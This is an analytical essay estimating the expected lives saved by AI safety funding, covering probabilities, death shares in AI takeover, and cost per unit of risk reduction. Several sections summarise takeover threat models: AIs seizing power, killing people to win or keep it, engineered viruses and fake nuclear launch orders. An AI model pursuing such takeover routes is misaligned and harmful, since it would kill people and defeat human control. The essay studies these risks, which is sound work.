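The freshman published *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* on April 8, 2026, with an adjustable calculator. For almost six weeks, its default was the 0.75% wrongly credited to Samotsvety. On May 18, the member corrected the figure to 25% and added that 0.75% was lower than the lowest individual forecast. The post had also cited a Samotsvety forecast of AGI from January 2026 that didn't exist. The author had used the AI model Claude to find sources, could no longer say where the 0.75% had come from, and had probably not checked it. A note at the top of the post now warns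 that other numbers may be wrong too.

For the invented $1 billion program, with 8.3 billion people, a death share of 1 and no adjustment for timing, the choice of probability has this effect:

| Probability entered | Where it comes from | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | $31,700 |
| 0.75% | The misattributed figure | $16,100 |
| 3% | Lowest individual at Samotsvety | $4,000 |
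| 14% | Samotsvety members new to effective altruism | $860 |
| 25% | Samotsvety's combined forecast | $480 |
| 91.5% | Highest individual at Samotsvety | $130 |

If the probability of catastrophe is 0.75%, the program costs three to five times as much per expected life saved as GiveWell's top charities. Changing only that probability to 25% lowers the program's cost to between one-eleventh and one-sixth of theirs.

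The error weakened the post's case for safety work. Using 0.75%, the author had concluded that a career in AI safety did as much good as giving $5.1 million a year to GiveWell's charities. The result scales with the probability, so 25% would raise that figure to about $170 million a year. The member who spotted the mistake thought the original settings still worked as a conservative estimate, and 0.75% does fall between the superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3% for extinction by 2100.

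Replacing 0.75% with 25% only partly corrects the calculation. Samotsvety estimated the probability of a takeover, which some or most people might survive, so the $480 in the table is too low unless a takeover would kill everyone.

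## Deaths in AI catastrophes that fall short of extinction

If an AI takeover would kill half of the 8.3 billion people alive today instead of all of them, the hypothetical program's cost per life saved doubles from $480 to about $960, using Samotsvety's 25% risk estimate. Preventing a takeover that would kill nobody saves no lives, however bad life under AI control would be.

Multiplying the probability of existential catastrophe by the world population, as Lifland did, therefore counts every survivor as dead. It also leaves out disasters that kill many people but from which humanity would recover. A pandemic that killed 5% of the population, or 415 million people, would probably be one of these. The popular shorthand "p(doom)" doesn't specify a number of deaths either. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains it as a best guess at the probability of "an existential catastrophe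 or doomsday scenario". Shulman and Thornley avoid this ambiguity by defining a catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people.

### How many people a takeover would kill

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organization Redwood Research estimates how many people would die if AI systems seized effectively all power against their developers' intentions. In that case, he expects about 50% of living people to die and puts the chance of extinction at about 25%. He calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative.

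Greenblatt considers three ways in which people could die. AIs might expand industry until Earth became uninhabitable, for example by boiling the oceans. They might kill people to win power or keep it, and failed attempts along the way could kill many more. Or they might want people dead, or want to change them in ways as bad as death. His figures all assume a takeover:

| How people die | Chance that a large share die | Chance of extinction | Average share killed |
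|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% | 15% | About 30% |
| The takeover itself, if industrial expansion doesn't cause extinction | Not given | 5% | 25% |
| AIs that want people dead | 8% | 4% | Not given |

Together these give his 25% chance of extinction. In the other 75% of takeovers, he expects about 35% of people to die on average, which adds 26 percentage points to the expected share of people killed. Multiplying the population by the chance of extinction alone would leave out about half of the expected deaths.

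Greenblatt's definitions raise the estimate slightly. His definition of "death" includes an AI rewiring someone's brain without consent so that they become a very different person. His definition of "extinction" includes cases where the last human dies up to 300 years after the takeover. If people lived out normal lives before humanity died out, nobody alive today would have died early, but his sum counts everyone alive today as killed in every extinction.

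Much of the disagreement about Greenblatt's estimate is over how much sparing people would slow the AIs' industrial expansion. He thinks that moving humans into shelters, or avoiding the worst environmental damage, would probably delay it by less than a month and very likely by less than a year. AIs that plan to spread across many galaxies would lose less than a billionth of the resources they could ever reach through such a delay, so even a very weak reason to keep humans alive could be enough.

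He gives an 85% chance that the AIs would have such a reason. Training might have given them some concern for people, or others, such as aliens they meet later, might reward them for sparing humans. He sets a 20% chance that a weak reason would not be enough, because the AIs are impatient, are racing against one another, or never get around to acting on it. Multiplying 85% by 80% gives roughly a 70% chance that weak reasons exist and suffice. After allowing for AIs with stronger reasons and AIs that don't want to expand quickly, he arrives at the 25% in the table.

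A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* objected that a billionth of the reachable universe may still be an entire galaxy, and an AI that slightly preferred humans to survive might always find something it would rather do with that galaxy. Similarly, someone who likes peaches much more than apples would spend their whole fruit budget on peaches. Greenblatt replied that he means a different kind of concern, where the AI gives up a tiny fraction of what it has even if that fraction is huge in absolute terms. People sometimes behave like this, but we can only guess whether AIs would, since the AIs in question haven't been built yet.

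Even an AI with some concern for people might not preserve them in a form they would accept. Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, thinks such an AI might build an optimized imitation of humanity instead of keeping the actual people alive. Greenblatt later raised his estimates of the chance that industrial expansion kills most people, to about 35%, and of the chance of something like extinction, to about 25%. He gave no new total, but if both figures apply to industrial expansion, the overall death share rises to a little under 60%.

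The violence of the takeover itself is also hard to predict. Greenblatt found the argument that human coups usually kill few people moderately persuasive, and a patient AI could gain power gradually without provoking a fight. Other commenters replied that coup leaders want a population to rule, while an AI with enough robots would not need people. A rogue AI only slightly more capable than humanity would also be vulnerable to missiles, sabotage and rival AIs, and an engineered virus would remove most of those threats at once.

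One commenter suggested that an AI could take over quickly by starting a nuclear war, perhaps with fake launch orders. Greenblatt guessed that even a large nuclear exchange would kill less than a quarter of humanity.

### Few deaths or nearly everyone

John Clark Levin, in a reply to Greenblatt, argued that AI would probably kill either very few people or almost everyone. He gave a 63% chance that superintelligent AI kills less than 1% of the population, a 29% chance that it either causes extinction or keeps a tiny remnant of humanity in zoo-like conditions, and an 8% chance of anything in between.

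Levin's main reason is that people would fight back. If the oceans were about to boil, humans would resist desperately, and they would either stop the AI or give it a reason to exterminate them. He also expects defenses to hold until they suddenly fail. Hospitals greatly reduce deaths in a pandemic, but the toll can jump once patients overwhelm them. Similarly, an army may protect civilians from a genocidal enemy, but massacres can follow quickly once the army loses.

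Levin compares the result to airliner accidents. Most kill nobody, and about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, because few combinations of speed and angle produce a crash that only half the passengers survive. He also doubts that a rogue AI would calculate what it would lose by sparing humans as carefully as Greenblatt assumes. He thinks that when today's systems defy people, it is usually because they have slipped into a delusional or malicious persona.

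These arguments work better against the idea of a single powerful AI carelessly killing half of humanity than against the idea of a long struggle among several AIs and governments, which could kill billions before anyone won. The Second World War's death toll fell between near zero and extinction, and a war that killed the same share of the population today would kill roughly 300 million people.

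Levin calculated from his figures that a takeover would kill about 89% of people on average. He seems to have counted only the 29% and the 8% as takeovers. If half of people die on average in the 8% group, expected deaths are 29 + 4 = 33 percentage points out of 37, or 89%. This leaves out the other 63 points, although an AI could take over and spare nearly everyone. If 29 of those 63 points were takeovers of this kind, the average share of people killed would be 33 out of 66, or 50%, the same as Greenblatt's.

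The two estimates are therefore closer than they look, and a donor should be careful about combining Levin's 89% with someone else's probability of takeover. Levin's own figures imply that AI will kill about a third of humanity in expectation, regardless of how many of the outcomes with almost no deaths count as takeovers. But multiplying his 89% by Samotsvety's 25% would overstate deaths if Samotsvety's forecast includes takeovers that kill almost nobody.

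Christiano's estimates from 2023 also imply about a 50% chance that an AI takeover would kill most people. He gave a 22% chance of a takeover and an 11% chance that most people would die because of one. A reader pointed out that the 11% covers only the first ten years after powerful AI arrives, so the eventual figure could be higher. Another commenter thought many humans would live reasonable lives after about half of takeovers.

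These estimates aren't really independent. Christiano argued in 2023 that sparing humans would take between a billionth and a trillionth of an AI's resources, and Greenblatt later argued much the same, though Christiano emphasized conflict among AIs more. A few days' delay hardly matters to AIs that have already won, but it could decide a war between two of them, and neither side could then protect people without risking defeat.

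Greenblatt thinks that moving from a 25% death share to 90% shouldn't change what most people do, but it could matter to someone comparing the costs of saving people alive today. At a 5% risk of takeover, the hypothetical program costs about $9,600 per life saved if the death share is 25% and $2,700 if it is 90%. GiveWell's range of $3,000 to $5,500 lies between the two.

### Disasters without a takeover

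Christiano's 20% chance of most people dying within ten years of powerful AI includes 9 percentage points for causes other than a takeover, such as more destructive wars or terrorism. Some of these could cause extinction. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a war in which countries program drone fleets to retaliate automatically whenever an enemy crosses certain lines. One violation triggers another, and the drones keep fighting as people die. In another scenario, a robotics company at war with governments releases a pathogen after secretly vaccinating its own staff. The paper gives no probabilities for its scenarios.

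The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) surveyed 46 experts and 22 leading forecasters about the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert put the baseline at 0.3% a year. According to the study itself, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, this rose to 1.5% if AI reached several capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems.

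That increase of 1.2 percentage points means at least 1,200 more expected deaths a year, but the number could be higher because 100,000 is only the minimum death toll for each epidemic. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* models attacks by lone individuals and estimates that an increase in annual risk from 0.15% to 1.0% would add about 12,000 expected deaths a year. Dividing the added deaths by the increase in risk gives an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. The model's increase in risk is smaller than the experts', but its estimate of added deaths is ten times the minimum implied by the experts' figures.

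Samotsvety (2024) estimated the chance that various causes would directly kill over a million people in a single year within the next decade. The group gave 10% for AI, 23% for war and 2.2% for biological weapons. Individual forecasts for AI ranged from 1% to 40%. One forecaster reached 40% by assuming a 40% chance of superintelligence, with a 70% chance of a million deaths if it arrived and a 20% chance if it didn't. This forecaster also counted wars fought with AI.

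These probabilities overlap, so adding them would count some deaths twice. If someone used an AI-designed biological weapon in a world war, the deaths would count under all three headings. A war might have happened without AI, in which case making AI safer wouldn't necessarily prevent it. Experts disagree about how much of the danger to attribute to AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the median expert said AI would account for about 67% of the risk of losing over a tenth of humanity if progress is rapid, but only about 30% if it is slow.

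Respondents to the same survey gave a 62% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. They most often expected this to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure and from cyberattacks, followed by military systems. A 62% chance of exactly 50 deaths amounts to 31 expected deaths, about as many as the rear seat belt warnings would prevent in a year. An infrastructure failure that killed no one would also count if it caused $100 billion in damage.

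For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts, who exchanged their reasoning anonymously over three rounds. The experts estimated the chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 from each of 24 risks, assuming no additional safety measures. The averages were 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities and 21.0% for AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks. These high figures are also easy to misuse in estimating deaths, because more than a million deaths was only one way for harm to count as catastrophic. According to MIT FutureTech's table of definitions, $100 billion in losses or a worldwide loss of privacy would also qualify.

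It is unclear how much of the 21% refers to deaths. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments produced probabilities of only 0.01% to 0.35% for a catastrophe causing at least 800 million deaths by 2030. Multiplying 21% by 8.3 billion would wrongly assume that every catastrophe kills everyone alive, while multiplying it by one million would leave out all deaths above the minimum.

### Adding up classes of severity

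The calculation can include both takeovers and smaller disasters if it divides the possible outcomes by how many people they kill:

expected deaths = people counted × sum over all classes of (probability × average death share)

The classes of catastrophe must not overlap. Forecasts usually give the chance of at least a certain number of deaths, so the probability of each class has to exclude the worse classes. For example, if there is a 10% chance that at least a million people die and a 5% chance that deaths exceed the upper limit of the class that starts at a million, that class gets the remaining 5%.

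An invented example for 8.3 billion people, with no adjustment for timing, could look like this:

| Outcome | Probability | Average death share | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 1.25% | 100% | 104 million |
| Takeover with survivors | 3.75% | 35% | 109 million |
| Major war or pandemic, no takeover | 2% | 5% | 8.3 million |
| Smaller disaster, no takeover | 3% | 0.1% | 0.2 million |
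| Total | 10% | | 221 million |

The first two rows divide a 5% risk of takeover in the proportions Greenblatt suggests. The other two probabilities are invented, but they bring the total to 10%, in line with Samotsvety's forecast of the probability of over a million deaths. Counting the whole 5% as extinction would give 415 million expected deaths. Allowing for survivors lowers that figure by nearly half, even with the smaller disasters included.

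If the $1 billion program removes 0.1% of the risk in every class, it saves 221,000 expected lives at about $4,500 each. Disasters without a takeover account for half of the total probability but only 4% of the expected deaths, so a donor with these beliefs could leave those disasters out and get almost the same estimate.

That wouldn't be true for someone who considers takeover very unlikely. If its probability were 0.05% instead of 5%, the first two rows would contribute about 2 million expected deaths, and the 8.3 million from major wars and pandemics would make up over three-quarters of the total. The two kinds of disaster contribute equally when the probability of takeover is about 0.2%, and below that, wars and pandemics account for most of the expected deaths.

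Forecasts from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament suggest that, even without such extreme skepticism, a calculation that includes only extinction could easily miss more than half of the expected deaths. The experts' median forecasts were 12% for the death of over a tenth of humanity and 3% for extinction, which leaves about 9% for catastrophes with survivors. Those catastrophes would cause more expected deaths than extinction if they killed over a third of people on average. The superforecasters' medians were 2% and 0.38%, so for them the average would only have to exceed 23%. Subtracting medians is a rough method, since different people may be at the median for each question.

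The classes also matter because a program rarely reduces every risk by the same fraction. If it doesn't, each row needs its own figure:

expected lives saved = people counted × sum over all classes of (probability × average death share × relative risk reduction)

In the example, a $1 billion program that affects only the risk of major wars and pandemics would save 8,300 expected lives if it removed 0.1% of that risk, at about $120,000 per life. To save as many people as the general program, it would have to remove about 2.7% of the risk. This may be realistic if preventing pandemics is much easier than keeping superintelligent AI under control, so the general program isn't necessarily better just because it addresses more expected deaths.

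### Protecting people and protecting the species

A takeover without deaths adds nothing to any row of the table, because the table measures harm only in deaths. Such a takeover could still harm everyone alive by permanently taking away their political freedom or their control over their own lives. This harm counts under the person-affecting view, since the victims are particular people who already exist.

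One could count a takeover that kills nobody by comparing life under AI control with death. If such a takeover has a 2% chance of happening, and people would consider it a tenth as bad as dying, then for 8.3 billion people it is equivalent to 16.6 million expected deaths, twice as many as in the war or pandemic row. The weight of a tenth is arbitrary, though, and Greenblatt notes that some outcomes for survivors could be as bad as death or worse.

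Refuges raise the opposite difficulty, because they can prevent extinction but save very few people alive today. A refuge is a shelter with enough supplies for a small group to survive a catastrophe and rebuild afterward. Suppose one costs $1 billion, holds 10,000 people and keeps them all alive in any catastrophe that would otherwise cause extinction. In such a catastrophe, it would lower the share of people who die from 100% to 99.9999%. With the 1.25% chance of extinction from the table, it saves 125 present lives in expectation, at $8 million each. Someone who counts future generations might consider it a bargain, since the survivors could have billions of descendants.

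Food reserves or vaccines that help the general population may do much more for people alive today. If $1 billion of preparations reduced the average toll of a major war or pandemic from 5% to 4% of the population, they would save about 1.7 million expected lives at $600 each, without changing the chance of extinction. Greenblatt mentions that, similarly, measures that fail to prevent an AI takeover in the long run could still reduce deaths from earlier failed attempts. Those measures would be very valuable for saving people alive today, but would do little for anyone mainly worried about who controls the future.

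## Risk reduction per dollar

The hypothetical $1 billion program removes 0.1% of the risk, but that number is invented, and published estimates have little more evidence behind them. Nobody can observe the arrival of advanced AI both with and without a grant, which is why Nuño Sempere (2026) rules out randomized trials in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*. Published estimates instead come from guesses, numbers borrowed from other fields, or calculations that work backwards from what donors would pay.

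### A guess about doubling the effort

Lifland's estimate of $375 per life uses a figure credited to 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice: another $100 million a year would cut AI risk by 1%. Lifland had to guess how long the spending would last and chose 30 years. Ten years would have lowered the estimate to $125. Lifland also assumed that the 1% was a relative reduction, which was unclear. If it meant a full percentage point, the estimate would be about $38.

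In 80,000 Hours' 2017 profile of the problem, Wiblin guesses that doubling the effort would reduce the risk by around 1%. The field was then receiving about $10 million a year, so doubling it would have cost that much again, a tenth of the amount in Lifland's version. The 1% appears in a table that scores how solvable the problem is. It is the organization's judgment after talking to researchers and a major donor, and nobody has tested it.

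Doubling the effort also costs more as a field grows. *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*, a later profile from 80,000 Hours, puts spending in 2020 at around $50 million. Keeping the 1% figure and updating only the spending would make the estimated cost of the same reduction five times as high.

### A figure from disease control

Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, assume that spending $250 billion over a century would cut the risk of extinction from biological weapons by 1%. They base the cost on a World Bank estimate that bringing human and animal health systems up to minimum international standards would take $1.9 billion to $3.4 billion a year. The World Bank expected this to prevent at least 20% of pandemics. Millett and Snyder-Beattie kept the 20% for smaller attacks but deliberately chose a more cautious 1% for extinction, because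 anyone trying to kill everybody would probably design the disease to defeat medical defenses.

Lifland applied this figure to biological risk and got about $104,000 per life, but settled on $1,000, judging that the paper was conservative and that better options might be 10 to 100 times as effective. For nuclear war, Lifland assumed that removing 1% of the risk would cost $25 billion, a tenth of the paper's cost.

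At the paper's original rate, $1 billion spent on AI safety would remove only 0.004% of the risk, and the hypothetical program would cost 25 times as much per life. But there is little reason to expect that rate to apply to AI. Better health systems require clinics, laboratories and staff in every country, while a method for making AI safer could be copied at almost no cost once found. But doctors know a great deal about stopping infections, and nobody yet knows how to control a superintelligent AI. Millett and Snyder-Beattie also did not need a precise price, since they mainly wanted to compare large biological risks with small ones, and that comparison does not depend on the $250 billion figure.

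### What donors would be willing to pay

Another widely reused figure came from a question on a forum. Linch (2021), in *How many EA 2021 USDs would you trade off against a 0.01% chance of existential catastrophe?*, asked what effective altruists should pay to lower existential risk by 0.01 percentage points. Linch was comfortable with $100 million, leaned weakly against paying $1 billion, and opposed paying far more than $10 billion. Linch derived the $100 million by working backwards from a single project that people had recently come to see as worth funding, but declined to name the project. Another participant gave a gut estimate of $1 billion.

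Linch (2022), in *.01% Fund*, then proposed a fund that would look for projects costing $100 million to $1 billion per 0.01 percentage points of risk reduction. The fund never started. Six months later, Linch called the range "relatively off-the-cuff" and thought the true cost was more likely to be higher than lower. The fund would also have focused on areas other than AI. Linch doubted that anyone could say confidently whether existing work on AI was raising or lowering the risk.

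Lifland nevertheless converted the range into $125 to $1,250 per life for general work on existential risk. Joshua TM, who worked in biosecurity grantmaking, objected that a funding threshold isn't an estimate of what money achieves. If GiveWell announced that it would only support charities that save a life for $500, that wouldn't show that any exist. He also suspected that Linch's willingness to pay already included the value of future generations, which would make it the wrong figure for someone who counts only present lives.

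Working backwards can also be circular. In the 2021 discussion, one participant calculated a price of $34 million to $340 million per 0.01 percentage points by assuming that a dollar given to a fund for existential risk does 10 to 100 times as much good as one given to global health. The participant warned that this was the wrong method. Anyone who used the result to compare AI safety with global health would get the original assumption back.

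Sempere thinks that people often confuse what something is worth with what they should pay for it. He once estimated that good headphones were worth $6,000 to $100,000 to him, and he would have paid $6,000 if he had to, but excellent ones cost less than $500. Lowering the risk of extinction by 0.01 percentage points saves an expected 830,000 people alive today. At GiveWell's $3,000 to $5,500 per life, that is worth $2.5 billion to $4.6 billion. As with the headphones, this is the most a donor should pay, and the calculation doesn't show how much less they could pay.

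Some published thresholds are even higher. Ajeya Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, mentioned a figure of $200 trillion for saving the world, or $20 billion per 0.01 percentage points of risk reduction. This was a conservative estimate for research into faster responses to new diseases, and she expected AI work to be more cost-effective. For someone counting only present lives, $20 billion would be far too much.

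### Sempere's three thresholds

Sempere wrote his review for the charity evaluator SoGive a few years ago and published it in July 2026. In it, he proposes three prices for reducing existential risk by 0.01 percentage points.

The lowest threshold is $5.4 million, and Sempere thinks funders should eagerly support anything that costs less. He estimated that donors had $3 billion to $15 billion available and that the total risk was 7% to 30%, then divided the money by the risk. The result is the average price donors would pay if spending everything they had eliminated the whole risk. The calculation doesn't account for how effectively money reduces risk, so the threshold would double if donors became twice as rich, even if research was no more effective.

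The highest estimate is about $3 billion. It is based on a hypothetical project that would employ 10 million to 100 million people for 5 to 50 years and reduce the risk from 100% to zero. Sempere would reject anything more expensive, because at a higher price even a project of that size would not solve the problem.

The third threshold is the only one based on an estimate of what safety research achieves. Sempere guesses that the AI safety community has reduced existential risk by 0.01% to 2%. He assumes it has 300 to 10,000 members, who each cost $70,000 to $150,000 a year and have worked for 3 to 7 years on average. This gives a price of $1.8 million to $1.25 billion per 0.01 percentage points of risk reduction. SoGive's editors thought the community might be smaller and might have achieved more, either of which would lower the price.

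This is an average for everyone in the field, so the next researcher may achieve less. Sempere argues that MATS, a program that trains selected researchers, probably does at least as well as the average because it attracts unusually talented people.

The model's median price per unit of risk reduction is $27 million, but the mean is $94 billion, because in some simulated cases the community achieves almost nothing and the price is enormous. To estimate expected lives saved, one should average the risk reduction per dollar instead of the dollars per unit of risk reduction. That average corresponds to a price of about $7.4 million, or about $9 per life when counting only people alive today. The $94 billion mean would give about $113,000 per life. The $9 figure is the right summary of Sempere's guesses, but it depends heavily on the most optimistic of them.

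### Why later dollars may do less

All of these figures are a single price, as if the first dollar and the ten-billionth did equally well. A common alternative is to assume logarithmic returns, where each doubling of total spending removes the same share of the original risk. If that share is *a*, and spending has grown from a starting amount S₀ to S, then:

risk removed = *a* × log₂(S ÷ S₀)

The logarithm counts the doublings. Going from $1 million to $1 billion takes about ten, so it removes about 10*a*. The effect of the next dollar is the slope of this curve:

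effect of the next dollar = *a* ÷ (S × ln 2) ≈ 1.44*a* ÷ S

Since *a* is constant, an extra dollar's effect depends only on how much people have already spent. The billionth dollar has a thousandth of the effect of the millionth, because it increases total spending by a thousandth of the percentage.

*Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) used this assumption to compare AI safety with preparing for a disaster that shuts down the world's industry, such as an extreme solar storm. The preparations include a backup radio network and instructions for farming without machines. People had spent less than $100,000 on them, while the paper assumed total spending of $3 billion on AI safety. If *a* were the same for both, the next dollar would do 30,000 times as much if spent on the preparations.

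The problems differ in size and difficulty, and the advantage is 5,000 times in one of the paper's models and 20 times in the other. Researchers who have studied these preparations wrote the paper, though two of the four have also published on AI safety.

The paper estimates that each dollar spent on AI safety at the $3 billion margin preserves between 8 × 10⁻¹⁵ and 5 × 10⁻¹² of humanity's long-term potential. If losing that potential means everyone dies, another $1 billion spent at this rate would lower the risk by 0.0008 to 0.5 percentage points. The hypothetical program's reduction of 0.005 points is toward the bottom of this range.

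The logarithmic curve determines how fast the effect falls, but the starting level has to come from another source. Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2022), in *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes*, trace their AI model to the Oxford Prioritisation Project's estimate of the cost-effectiveness of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small AI safety organization. Among other changes, they raised the cost of a researcher, replaced the average effect with the marginal one, and dropped one calculation method while keeping a much more uncertain one. The top of their range is about 600 times the bottom.

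### How much the field has spent

To use the curve today, we need the total spent so far. Wiblin reports spending of $3 million in 2015 and about $9 million in 2017, and *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites the same 2017 figure. Spending reached about $50 million in 2020.

Recent totals are harder to find because some large donors don't publish all their grants. According to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, the philanthropic adviser Longview directed over $60 million in 2025, more than twice as much as the year before. The total on Longview's website rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June 2026. If that pace continued, Longview would direct about $350 million in 2026. Macroscopic Ventures plans to give $100 million this year, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund plans to give $20 million to $40 million.

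These three total nearly $500 million, although some of the money may go to other causes. The total excludes Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which gave about $1 billion to all causes in 2025. The bulletin couldn't determine how much of Coefficient Giving's unpublished giving went to AI safety.

A reasonable guess is that the whole field will spend $500 million to $1 billion in 2026. Assuming steady growth in the years without data, total spending will reach about $1.5 billion to $2.5 billion by the end of 2026, approaching the $3 billion that Denkenberger and colleagues assumed. These figures exclude government programs and what AI companies spend on their own safety teams.

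Suppose that Wiblin's 1% holds for every doubling of the total. He was describing the effort at the time, but total and yearly spending double at about the same rate when a field grows steadily. The effect of new money then falls like this:

| Total spent so far | When | Cost of removing another 1% of the risk | Share of the risk removed by another $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | About 2017 | $20 million | 0.07% |
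| $100 million | About 2020 | $100 million | 0.014% |
| $2 billion | End of 2026 | $2 billion | 0.0007% |
| $20 billion | Possible future | $20 billion | 0.00007% |

A dollar given now reduces the risk about a hundredth as much as one given in 2017. Even so, raising the total from $2 billion to $3 billion would remove almost 0.6% of the risk, about six times what the hypothetical program achieves for the same money. With a 5% risk of extinction, further donations would save present lives more cheaply than GiveWell's charities until the total reached $18 billion to $33 billion. But if each doubling removed only 0.1% of the risk, that threshold would fall to $1.8 billion to $3.3 billion, which is roughly the current total. Nobody has the evidence to say which value of *a* is closer to the truth.

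The published figures are easier to compare when they all use the same unit. Where a source gives a relative reduction, this table assumes a 10% risk of extinction:

| Figure | Cost per 0.01 percentage points | What the effect of money rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland's version of 80,000 Hours' 1% | $300 million | A guess |
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie, applied to AI | $25 billion | A cautious assumption about disease |
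| Linch | $100 million–$1 billion | A price that donors might accept |
| Sempere, for safety research | $1.8 million–$1.25 billion | A guess about the field's achievements |
| Denkenberger and colleagues | $20 million–$12.5 billion | A model of safety research, after $3 billion |
| 1% per doubling | $140 million | Wiblin's guess, after $2 billion |

Most of these prices are below $2.5 billion, the point at which saving people alive today through AI safety costs as much per life as GiveWell's cheapest estimate. However, several come from people who were already inclined to fund this kind of work and who often knew of one another's numbers.

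### Money that arrives later

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, thinks a donor should consider the field's future spending as well as its past spending. In a reply to Lifland, he guessed that the first $1 billion spent on reducing existential risk is very cost-effective, but expected donors and governments to spend at least tens of billions over the next few decades. Further donations would then do 10 to 100 times less good than the first billion, so someone who counts only present lives could easily prefer to fund malaria nets.

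His argument works because donors can replace one another. If a project is good enough, someone will probably fund it eventually, so a donor who pays for it today frees a later donor to fund something else. The donation's real effect is whatever the later donor funds instead. With logarithmic returns, an increase from $2 billion to $20–200 billion would reduce the effect of the last dollar by a factor of 10 to 100, in line with Todd's guess.

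Much more money could plausibly flow into AI safety. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (PierreChuzeville, 2026) cites an estimate that philanthropic assets of about $370 billion could support spending of $37 billion to $100 billion a year across many causes. If 5% of that went to AI safety, the field would receive about $2 billion to $5 billion a year, which could double its cumulative spending within about a year.

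But later money can only replace today's if it arrives in time, and research that takes five years has to start well before the danger comes. Todd's discount therefore makes most sense for someone who expects decades of further spending before a catastrophe could happen. For someone who expects the danger within a few years, the $2 billion already spent is a better basis for estimating a donation's effect.

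Lifland doubted that the first dollars were so effective. AI safety had no established methods in its early years, so there may not have been any easy, useful projects waiting for money. Lifland was also unsure whether the early work had done any good overall, apart from recruiting people. If early money had no proven uses, the table above overstates how much the effect has fallen since 2017. Todd agreed that returns might even have increased over the first $100 million or the first 100 people, but still thought logarithmic returns were the best guess overall. By the spending figures above, the field passed $100 million around 2020.

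### Replaced money and added risk

A grant may also replace money that another donor would have given this year. If *d* is the share of the grant that others would otherwise have paid, then:

net risk reduction = (1 − *d*) × effect of the funded work + *d* × effect of the freed money − any increase in risk

Suppose other donors would have covered 80% of a $1 million grant, and they instead spend their $800,000 on safety work that is half as effective. The grant then achieves 20% + 40% = 60% of what it seems to. If they instead give the $800,000 to GiveWell's charities, the grant reduces AI risk by a fifth as much as it seems to, but the freed money prevents 145 to 267 deaths from other causes. Those lives belong in the total for someone who counts only people alive today.

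Replacement can also give donors a reason to wait. Sempere describes two funders who agree on the best project but disagree about the second best. Each wants the other to fund the best one so that it can spend its own money on its second choice. If both wait, the best project may get its money late or not at all.

The last term in the formula has a minus sign because some safety work may make a catastrophe more likely. Sempere notes that people in the rationality community, which overlaps with AI safety, helped found DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The success of these companies attracted imitators who cared less about safety. Drawing attention to how powerful AI could become might also have encouraged others to build it. Sempere left this harm out of his estimate because he considered technical research relatively harmless. His prices are therefore too low if the community also increased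 the risk.

In the example with 1% per doubling, the next $1 billion lowers a 5% risk by only about 0.03 percentage points, so helping one more company join the race might cancel the benefit.

Funders could respond by supporting only work that seems unlikely to speed up AI, such as interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. Sempere points out that even this work could draw attention to AI's power, but he also suggests that most of the harm from attention may have already happened. That is a good argument for new grants, since companies are now competing to build advanced AI whether or not safety researchers talk about it. It doesn't help an estimate that predicts the effect of new money from the field's past record, because that record includes the harm.

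### Looking for results

Better evidence would have to come from narrower questions. Sempere suggests comparing applicants who barely got into a training fellowship with those who barely missed out. If the first group did much more useful research, the fellowship probably helped. However, few organizations working on existential risk have used randomization to measure their effects, and most projects are too few in number or too different to compare statistically. Even a clear result would be measured in papers or careers, and someone would still have to guess how much a paper reduces risk.

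Dickens reviewed 34 areas of AI safety and 77 organizations for Rethink Priorities. He concludes that technical and policy research reduces risk only if governments and AI companies adopt its recommendations, and that too few people work on persuading them to do so. This is a reason to doubt estimates of how much research funding reduces risk that don't account for adoption.

For instance, suppose that $1 million of research has a 10% chance of producing a useful safety method, that companies would have a 20% chance of adopting the method, and that adopting it would remove 0.1% of the risk. The expected reduction is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.1% = 0.002% of the risk. If a $200,000 campaign could raise the chance of adoption to 30%, it would add another 0.001%, which is two and a half times as much per dollar as the research. The same campaign for a method that already exists would reduce risk by ten times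 as much, because it wouldn't depend on the research succeeding.

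## Risk reduction per researcher

Money reduces AI risk largely by paying people to work on it, so the expected lives saved can also be estimated per additional researcher. The usual unit is the microdoom. Averting one microdoom means lowering the absolute probability of existential catastrophe by one in a million. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, this saves 8,000 of the 8 billion people alive today in expectation. If it would kill half of them, as Greenblatt expects an AI takeover would, the figure is 4,000.

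### Three models from 2023

Three simple models from 2023 estimate how many microdooms one additional career averts. They assume that existential risk from AI is above 20% and that about 350 people were working on AI safety at the time.

The first model applies logarithmic returns to people instead of money. A workforce of 100,000 would remove 20 percentage points of risk. With N people in the field:

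risk removed = 0.20 × ln N ÷ ln 100,000

effect of one more person ≈ 0.20 ÷ (N × ln 100,000)

Since ln 100,000 is about 11.5, the 351st person averts 0.20 ÷ (350 × 11.5), or about 49 microdooms. That is roughly 400,000 lives among people alive today.

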